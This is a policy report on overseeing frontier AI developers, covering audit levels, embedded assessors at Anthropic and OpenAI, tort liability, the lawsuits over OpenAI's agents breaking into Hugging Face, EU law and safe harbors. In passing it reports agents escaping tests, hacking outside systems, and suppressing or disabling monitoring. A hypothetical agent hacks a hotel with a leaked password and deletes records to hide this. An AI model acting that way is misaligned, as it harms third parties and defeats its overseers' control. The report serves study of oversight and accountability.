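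UK AISI, the government's testing institute, is not a regulator, and there are good reasons to keep it that way, even though giving it regulatory powers could strengthen government testing. Companies may speak more freely to scientists who cannot fine them. It is also easier for scientists to report that a test was flawed if they have not already used it to justify a ban. In July, the institute had to investigate its own misconfigured test, and if it had been the regulator, it would also have had to decide whether to penalize itself.

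The main objection is that a tester without legal powers depends on companies' goodwill. A testing institute could have a legal right to examine models while another body decides what to do about the findings. US aviation divides powers in a similar way. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and can demand records and testimony, but only the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft or fine airlines.

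### How much an audit can assure

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. The table compares the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

| Level | Status in January 2026 | What the auditors see and can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline | They rely heavily on information from the company and speak mainly about a particular system |
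| AAL-2 | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers | They see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | They take still less for granted and examine the full range of systems and processes |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | They see enough to rule out serious deception by the company |

Auditors need more access at higher levels. This may include access to the inside of the model, the training process, records of how the company divides its computing power, board papers and interviews with staff. Where information is too sensitive to copy, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarize material that the auditors are not allowed to see directly.

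The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters a great deal for a binding rule. At AAL-1, an auditor sees only what the company hands over, so they can check the reasoning in a safety report but would probably not notice if the company had left out a bad result.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testers used to see a model mainly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during development, when no test of a finished model could have caught them. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders cannot examine by testing the model alone.

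An embedded assessor works inside the company. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. The terms of these arrangements differ considerably.

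| Assessor | Task and staffing | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams; staff may talk to METR as to colleagues | Anthropic has no veto and may redact only narrow categories, such as customer data and model designs; METR may criticize the redactions |
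| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months examining whether models undermine human control | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; conversations with pre-approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| METR at OpenAI | The first assessment covers misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Saved versions of the model, records of its training and tests, and monitoring records | METR publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays |
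| Transluce at OpenAI | A six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, starting in early December | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally, with their full written reasoning | Its own report, with redactions; nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers monitor and debug training | The inner workings of models | Findings as the work proceeds, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

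OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

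Staff conversations and messages are important evidence for an assessor. Before the Hugging Face attack, an assessor who saw only models and test records could have missed the employees' emailed warnings and the on-call staff's decision to let the test continue.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI also limits how Apollo can use what employees say. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

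Transluce negotiated two useful protections. It will report which requests for further access OpenAI approved or refused. It will also give its unredacted findings, including parts the public will not see, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members have some authority over the company.

### What METR could report about Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the clearest example so far of what an assessor working inside a company can achieve. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speed-up came from AI doing research. It assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot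 Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

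METR could publish these conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table describing in general terms what it had seen but could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress, possible bottlenecks and forecasts. The bottlenecks matter especially to outsiders because they affect whether the acceleration will continue.

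Anthropic said the redacted material "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern if the danger comes from companies racing one another. But because of the redactions, outsiders cannot repeat the full analysis, and METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. The redaction rights were also broader than the narrow categories Anthropic had announced in October, possibly because the work began in August.

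Even so, METR revealed how close Anthropic thought AI had come to doubling the speed of its research, which readers of the company's public report could not have known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just below two times, and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version.

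In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR, an outside reviewer, had used internal evidence to question one of Anthropic's findings in public, although it could not make the company change it.

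A regulator could see evidence that companies withhold from the public. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish redacted reports, provided that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes further and wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the METR report and related information. Protecting commercial secrets is a good reason to withhold evidence from competitors, but a much weaker one for withholding it from a government office that can keep it confidential.

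### When a developer chooses its assessor

An assessor that wants a developer to hire it again has a reason to go easy on that developer, even if nobody asks it to. Accountants have faced this conflict for much longer than AI evaluators. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Enron collapsed the next year, after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits by nearly $600 million.

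Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The law bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and makes independent directors, not managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors' work. Companies still pay their auditors, and in 2023 the board's inspectors found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

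*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it cannot show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone.

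Assigning assessors would also prevent developers from shopping for a favorable result, which can work even when every assessor is honest. Suppose each assessor catches 90% of dangerous models and their mistakes are independent. A single assessor would pass a dangerous model 10% of the time. A developer that could privately try five assessors and publish only the best result would have a 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, chance of getting at least one pass for a dangerous model. Requiring developers to disclose every assessment they commission would remove much of this advantage.

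Several AI assessors already refuse payment. METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it used the company's models free of charge. Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI beyond computing and workspace. Both still depend on the company they are assessing for access, and METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access.

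Personal ties can also create a conflict. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that METR could meet the independence rules that bind accountants, and adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners.

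METR appears willing to criticize Anthropic's work. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. Its terms have also improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although the company made no redactions.

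Brundage and colleagues propose rules that would rely less on an assessor's character. Assessors would disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms and wait a set period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the accounting board, could withdraw an assessor's accreditation. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards. The proposed US FRONTIER Act would have the government license private assessors.

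Strict independence rules could leave too few people to do the work. Frontier AI assessment is a small field, and many of its experts have worked at the companies or know people who work there. A levy on developers could fund training for more experts, and a regulator could assign them to companies. Until there are enough, some conflicts of interest will be unavoidable, so a second team could recheck the most important findings.

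In the November assessment, METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check partway through. To finish it, METR needed a legal right to see the records. A central fund would have made no difference, because METR was working without pay.

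## Who is legally responsible when an AI system causes harm

A lawsuit can create a legal right to see a company's records, a right METR lacked at Anthropic. Once a case is under way, a US court can order the company to hand over documents and its staff to answer questions under oath. If the company loses, the court can make it pay for the harm or change how it works.

Many of these cases fall under tort law, which lets people sue over harm even when they have no contract with whoever caused it. Judges in each US state have developed it case by case, so a developer may be liable in one state and not in another. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that tort law already applies to AI developers, because everyone has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. But courts have had few chances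 to decide what that duty requires of a company building frontier models.

### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

A victim can sue on several grounds, which differ in what the victim has to prove.

| Ground | What the victim must prove | Main difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | Nobody has settled what reasonable care means for a frontier developer |
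| Product liability | A product had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings, and the defect caused the harm | Courts may decide that software is not a product |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The activity caused the harm, however careful the defendant was | Courts rarely add new activities to the list |

Product liability is only partly strict, although lawyers often call it strict. If a car leaves the factory with a bolt missing, the carmaker is liable for the harm this causes, even if the factory was well run. But when the alleged fault is in the design, courts in many states ask whether the maker could have chosen a safer design at a reasonable cost, which is close to asking whether it was careful. Copies of an AI model are identical, so claims about AI usually concern the design or the warnings.

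According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the most common view in 2024 was that software does not count as a product under product liability law unless it is part of a physical object. The following year, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, but the parties later agreed to settle. Plaintiffs therefore tend to plead both strict product liability and negligence. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), the plaintiff alleges a design defect and a failure to warn, each on both grounds. If the court decides that OpenAI's software is not a product, he still has the negligence claims.

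Strict liability for dangerous activities traditionally covers activities such as storing explosives in a town or keeping wild animals. Judges consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how unusual the activity is and how much society gains from it. Frontier AI development might qualify, since only a few companies do it and an accident could do enormous harm. But courts usually stop applying this rule once a company has sold the dangerous object, so it fits a developer's own tests of a hacking model better than a model customers already use.

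There is a good economic argument for strict liability. In a negligence case, the court looks at how carefully a company ran a test, but seldom asks whether it should have run 1,200 agents or only 100. Under strict liability, every extra agent adds to the damages the company can expect to pay, so the company has a reason to consider the number too. Victims also do not have to work out which precaution the company failed to take, when they cannot see how it operates. The main objection is that developers would pay for all the harm while much of the benefit of a useful model goes to others, so they may hold back models that would do more good than harm.

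### One harmful act and three possible defendants

Suppose a travel company offers its customers an AI agent built on a developer's model. A customer tells the agent to get a refund from a hotel. The agent finds a leaked password online, logs in to the hotel's computers, issues the refund and deletes the booking records to hide what it did. The hotel loses $500,000.

To win a negligence case, the hotel has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage.

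| Step | Developer | Travel company | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty: did they owe the hotel reasonable care? | Probably, if it could foresee that the model might hack outsiders | Yes, since it set the agent to work on hotels | Yes, but a refund request creates little foreseeable risk |
| Breach: did they fail to take that care? | Perhaps, if it skipped tests or ignored earlier incidents | Perhaps, if it let the agent log in anywhere without approval | No, unless the customer encouraged hacking |
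| Causation: did that failure lead to the loss? | Yes, if better safeguards would have stopped the login | Yes, if an approval step would have stopped it | Hard to show for an ordinary request |
| Damage: is it a loss the law will compensate? | Depends on how the court treats deleted data | The same | The same |

To prove causation, the hotel must show that it would have avoided the loss if the defendant had been careful, and that the loss was a foreseeable result of the carelessness. Each company will probably blame the other. If the customer had deliberately used the agent to hack the hotel, the developer could argue that this crime was an intervening cause, which breaks the link between the developer's carelessness and the loss. Courts tend to accept that argument only when the misuse was unforeseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ, as they have over gun manufacturers'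 liability for shootings.

The hotel may never get this far, because it might see only that someone logged in with a valid password. The records showing that an AI agent logged in belong to the travel company and the developer.

Damage can be hard to establish in cyberattack cases. Courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases between strangers, and they disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. If the agent had tampered with the hotel's pumps and flooded the basement, the property damage would be clear. California's computer crime law also lets the owner of a hacked computer recover its losses, but the owner has to show that the defendant acted knowingly.

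More than one party can be responsible. A jury might assign 60% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the travel company and 10% to the hotel for leaving a leaked password active. The hotel would recover $450,000 of its $500,000 loss. The developer's contract may require the travel company to reimburse the developer, but the hotel can still sue both companies because it never signed that contract.

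An AI system cannot be a defendant, because it is not a legal person and has no money. When Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount, the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him. Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault.

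### When skipping a precaution is negligent

Judges need some way to decide how much care is reasonable. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. In Hand's formula, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*

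Here *B* is the burden of taking the precaution, *P* is the reduction in the probability of an accident, and *L* is the size of the loss.

If a precaution costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points, it prevents $100 million in expected harm (0.001 × $100 billion). That is five times its cost, so a company that skips it is negligent.

Nobody can measure *P* this precisely for a rare AI disaster, since even thousands of trials without an accident cannot distinguish a small risk from none. Judges seldom do the calculation, and juries usually hear only that the defendant had to act as a reasonable person would. The formula is most useful when the precaution is a small burden. OpenAI could have paused its cyber tests after the alarm of June 27, and the burden of a few days' delay was probably small compared with the harm that hacking agents could do if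 they escaped.

### When the company cannot pay for the harm

A court can use the formula to work out what precautions a company should take, but the company's own decision depends on what it expects to pay, and it cannot pay more than it has. If the company in the example is worth only $10 billion, that is the most it can lose in a $100 billion disaster. The precaution therefore saves it only 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million, in expected damages. That is less than the $20 million the precaution costs, so the company has no financial reason to take it, even though everyone together would be $80 million better off if it did.

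| Most the company can pay | Expected damages the precaution saves | Worth $20 million to the company? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | No |
| $20 billion | $20 million | Breaks even |
| $50 billion | $50 million | Yes |
| $100 billion or more | $100 million | Yes |

The table assumes that victims always sue and win. If they won only one case in ten, even a company with $100 billion would save just $10 million. Larger damages would not help with the smaller company, because it could not pay those either.

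Negligence can work better than strict liability here. Suppose the precaution cuts the risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. Under strict liability, the $10 billion company pays for any accident whether or not it took the precaution, so the precaution saves it $10 million, as before. Under negligence, the company owes nothing if it took the precaution. If it didn't, and the court holds it liable for any accident that follows, its expected bill is 0.003 × $10 billion, or $30 million, and the precaution becomes worthwhile. But the saving falls back to $10 million if the court excuses accidents that the precaution would not have prevented.

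Even the largest developers may be unable to pay for a disaster they cause, because a high valuation is not cash and much of it could disappear afterward. Smaller developers have less to lose, and some possible disasters would cost far more than $100 billion. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider an enormous bill unfair. A regulator can avoid much of this problem by requiring the precaution in advance, since the company then only has to find the $20 million it costs. Compulsory insurance could also help.

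### How a developer's warning becomes evidence

Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable company in the defendant's position would have expected that kind of harm. A developer's own warning is good evidence of this, and American courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's statements against it.

Warnings that a company gives or receives can count against it. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* over the Hugging Face break-in, California Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Florida's suit over ChatGPT alleges that OpenAI and Sam Altman disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit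 against OpenAI*.

A warning can prove that a company knew its models could hack, but the company may still have taken every reasonable precaution. A clear warning can even help the company if a customer read and ignored it, though this would not work against Hugging Face, which never agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests.

If warnings help plaintiffs, company lawyers may advise against making them. A developer would gain little by staying silent about well-known dangers, because courts ask what a company should have known, including from warnings others have published, and failing to warn customers is itself a ground for liability. The incentive to stay silent is much stronger for a specific internal finding. If nobody outside the company knows that its agents reached the internet last month, the company's own record may be a future plaintiff's best evidence. The company then has a reason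 not to write the finding down, or not to run the test at all, and these are the findings a regulator most needs.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is mixed evidence on whether lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing information. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes how Bonta used two of the company's recent disclosures against it. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. OpenAI was already facing lawsuits when it made both disclosures, but Bonta also alleges that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

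Hospitals have faced the same dilemma over whether to admit mistakes. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation in the early 2000s. New claims then fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters, although other changes in those years may explain part of the drop. The comparison with AI developers is imperfect because a hospital can make an offer to an injured patient, while a developer often does not know who its victims will be.

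American law already limits the use of some safety work as evidence in court. Plaintiffs generally cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. They also cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in a suit for damages. A similar rule for AI could require developers to report incidents to a government body and bar the use of those reports in damages cases. Victims should still be able to obtain the original logs and messages, because otherwise a developer could keep damaging evidence out of court by reporting it.

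### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in

On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. It sued on its own behalf rather than bringing a class action for victims. Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, took no action. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes LASST's central claim: "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents."

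LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly entering Hugging Face's systems, or causing its agents to enter them, without permission. It brought the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs sue over a business's violation of other laws but does not give them damages. LASST is asking for an injunction forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, including through AI agents.

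To sue under that law, LASST must show that it itself suffered a loss. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the group is relying on dozens of hours of staff time it diverted to briefing regulators and the public about the break-in. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a loss in a doctors' association's suit against an insurer, provided that the organization did not spend the time preparing for the lawsuit.

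Proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly" will probably be harder. California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI prevents OpenAI from arguing that only the agents were responsible, but it does not establish that anyone at the company knew. LASST alleges that employees or officers had actual knowledge or deliberately avoided learning the facts (willful blindness). According to LASST, agents had reached the internet by May 26 and took control of the Artifactory software on June 26. OpenAI took the compromised software offline on July 5 and restarted the tests two days later, just before the attack. This is strong evidence that staff knew the test environment was insecure, but it does not prove they knew that agents would break into another company. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

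Bonta filed California's own suit in the same court on November 16. He alleges that OpenAI misled people by promising secure test environments and constant oversight, and that its testing is a public nuisance. The suit does not depend on the computer crime law.

A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air. The state does not have to identify every victim. State and local governments have tried to use public nuisance law against makers of harmful products. California courts held paint companies liable for lead paint in homes, but Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against an opioid maker. California Attorney General Bonta's case is closer to the factory example, because he is objecting to tests that OpenAI ran itself. To show that the danger continues, he cites similar attacks discovered since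 July and OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

The deception claim may be easier to prove, since a court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did. On this claim, the company's reassurances hurt its defense more than its warnings do.

Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make the company give up profits from the risky ones and impose civil penalties. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if it counted eighty losses of control, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users.

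OpenAI's spokesperson replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge and that the suit singles OpenAI out. He also pointed to the reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Even if OpenAI's precautions were normal for the industry, a court could find them inadequate. In a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their cargo in a storm, Hand ruled that the owners should have provided working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tugs had them.

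Neither suit had produced a reported ruling by late November. On November 22, Bonta wrote in his newsletter that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI can ask the court to dismiss the claims before any trial, and a final judgment could take years.

Other plaintiffs are asking courts for even broader orders. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits seek an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They cite incidents such as an agent's access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Florida's June suit includes claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida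 sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In September the state also asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

If a judge granted Florida's request, the court would act much like a regulator. It would have to decide who counts as an independent tester, which tests they should run and what result should stop a project, probably with less technical help than a specialist agency would have. The order would also bind only OpenAI, leaving its competitors free to continue.

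### European liability law

The European Union planned two laws to help victims of AI, but it has adopted only one. The European Commission proposed the other, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. Victims would still have had to prove that someone was at fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company had broken certain duties of care, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's harmful output. The company could then have tried to prove otherwise.

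In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Fault-based claims still depend on the ordinary law of each member state.

The new Product Liability Directive did pass, and member states must apply it from December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and treats software, including AI, as a product, an issue that still divides American courts. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless.

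The directive also makes a defect and its causal link to the harm easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, though the company can still disprove it.

A developer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove this defense. A developer that had already published a warning about the behavior would find this defense hard to use.

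Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use for work. If the travel company's agent deleted a customer's family photographs, the customer might have a claim, but the hotel would not. Hugging Face could not claim either, because it is a company. The directive also applies only to products placed on the market or put into service, which probably excludes a research model that its developer is still testing.

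Some members of the European Parliament want to close this gap. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute says that Brando Benifei, Axel Voss, Kim van Sparrentak and others have pointed to gaps in the law since the recent incidents. He says that neither individuals nor European businesses are fully protected when large AI companies run experiments that cause harm. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the European Commission's technology policy, has repeatedly said that the EU's AI Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents. The act allows the Commission to fine developers, but a fine does not compensate anyone whose computers an agent has damaged.

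Reviving the withdrawn directive might not be enough. It would have let businesses as well as individuals claim compensation, but its rules on disclosing evidence covered only AI systems for high-risk uses such as hiring. To help a European company in Hugging Face's position, a new law would need to cover models that developers are still testing.

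## Whether passing a test should protect a developer from lawsuits

A developer that pays for an audit and passes it will want the result to count in court. A legislature can give it one of three effects:

- **Evidence:** the jury weighs the audit along with everything else it hears about the developer's care.
- **Rebuttable presumption:** the court assumes that the developer was careful until the plaintiff produces evidence that it was not.
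- **Safe harbor:** the court throws out certain claims, even if the developer was careless.

Unless a legislature decides otherwise, American courts treat compliance with safety rules as evidence of reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that breaking a rule is powerful evidence of negligence, but following it does not prove that a company was careful enough.

### One accident under three rules

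California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a bill to create a safe harbor. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of that version, describes a hypothetical company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but sends the cars out anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian.

Suppose the family's losses are $5 million, the developer carelessly left a flaw in the software, and a jury would put 70% of the fault on the fleet company and 30% on the developer.

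| Effect of the certificate | What happens in court | Who bears the $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The jury hears about the certificate but still finds the developer careless | Fleet company $3.5 million, developer $1.5 million |
| Presumption of the developer's care | The family has to produce evidence of the flaw | The same if it succeeds; if not, the fleet company pays everything |
| Safe harbor for both companies | The court dismisses both claims | The family |

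The last row follows the original SB 813, which protected everyone who used a certified system unless their misconduct was intentional. If a narrower safe harbor protected only the developer, the family could recover at least $3.5 million from the fleet company, and state law would determine whether that company also had to pay the developer's share.

After the committee's objections, the bill's author agreed to replace the safe harbor with a presumption that a plaintiff could overcome by introducing contrary evidence that the court accepted. Plaintiffs in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness, so this presumption would have changed little. A presumption that only "clear and convincing" evidence could overcome would protect developers much more.

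### Ball's proposal for private governance

Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a safe harbor limited to misuse. He was then a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813. His system would work as follows:

1. A legislature authorizes a government commission to license private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
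2. Each private body publishes safety and security standards. Developers decide whether to join the system and which body to use.
3. The body certifies developers that meet its standards and audits them once a year.
4. Nobody can bring a tort claim against a certified developer for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. A developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, meaning far more careless than in an ordinary lapse. The private body can also withdraw the protection if the developer stops complying.
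6. The commission audits the private bodies and can revoke the license of one that acts negligently, for example by ignoring violations.

The safe harbor would not cover a developer's own use of its models. More than a year before the Hugging Face attack, Ball gave the example of an OpenAI model that escapes from a test and defrauds people online, and he thought OpenAI should probably be liable. His proposal also would not change consumer protection law, so California could still sue a certified developer for deceiving the public.

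Ball compares AI to the telephone network. If someone defrauds thousands of people by phone, the victims cannot sue the phone company. He argues that a technology with so many uses has too many possible misuses for its maker to be liable for all of them. He also argues that lawsuits would let judges and juries without special expertise write the first safety standards. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money, even if someone else is more to blame.

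The telephone comparison is weak in one respect, because an AI developer can monitor requests and refuse dangerous ones, while a phone company does not normally listen to calls and cut off the fraudulent ones. Ball lists monitoring and resistance to jailbreaks among the tasks that only the developer can take primary responsibility for. He would use certification rather than lawsuits to get developers to do this work.

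His safe harbor most helps a developer that was careless but not reckless, and it does so at the victim's expense. A careful developer should win a negligence case without it, though only after paying its lawyers and risking a mistaken verdict, and a reckless developer would lose the protection.

### Lenient certifiers, unpaid victims and outdated tests

The Judiciary Committee warned of a race to the bottom among certifiers competing for developers' business. Ball would address this by having all of a certifier's clients lose their protection if the commission revokes its license for negligently overseeing one of them. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax.

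This threat is less convincing in an industry with so few companies. If two certifiers divided the frontier developers between them, revoking one certifier's license could expose half the industry to lawsuits, so a commission might hesitate to do it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports licensed verifiers, argues that each verifier would also have a track record to protect. But credit rating agencies had track records and government recognition before the 2008 financial crisis, and they took payment from the companies whose securities they rated. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that it had given its top rating in 2006. Having the government assign certifiers, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, would work better, though it would also remove some of the competition that Ball wants.

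The objection about compensation is harder to answer. Suppose a criminal in another country uses a certified model to shut down a clinic's computers. The clinic can sue the criminal, but it will probably never find him. Under Ball's proposal it could not sue the developer for ordinary negligence.

Ball replies that certification aims to prevent such harm, and that lawsuits compensate people inefficiently. He cites estimates that victims receive only about half of the money paid out in tort cases, compared with 85% in the federal program for people injured by vaccines. That program is a good model, but it pairs legal protection for manufacturers with a victims' fund financed by a tax on each dose, and Ball's proposal has no such fund. He does suggest that legislators could limit the safe harbor to smaller harms, such as incidents causing less than $500 million in property damage. That limit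 would help the victims of a catastrophe but not the clinic.

A safe harbor can also reward the wrong precautions. Suppose a developer passes its annual audit in January, and in March researchers publish a jailbreak that the audit did not cover. If the certificate is only evidence, a jury can ask why the developer did nothing from March onward. Under a safe harbor, the developer has little financial reason to act before the next audit, unless inaction would amount to gross negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that safety practices across the industry could stop improving for this reason.

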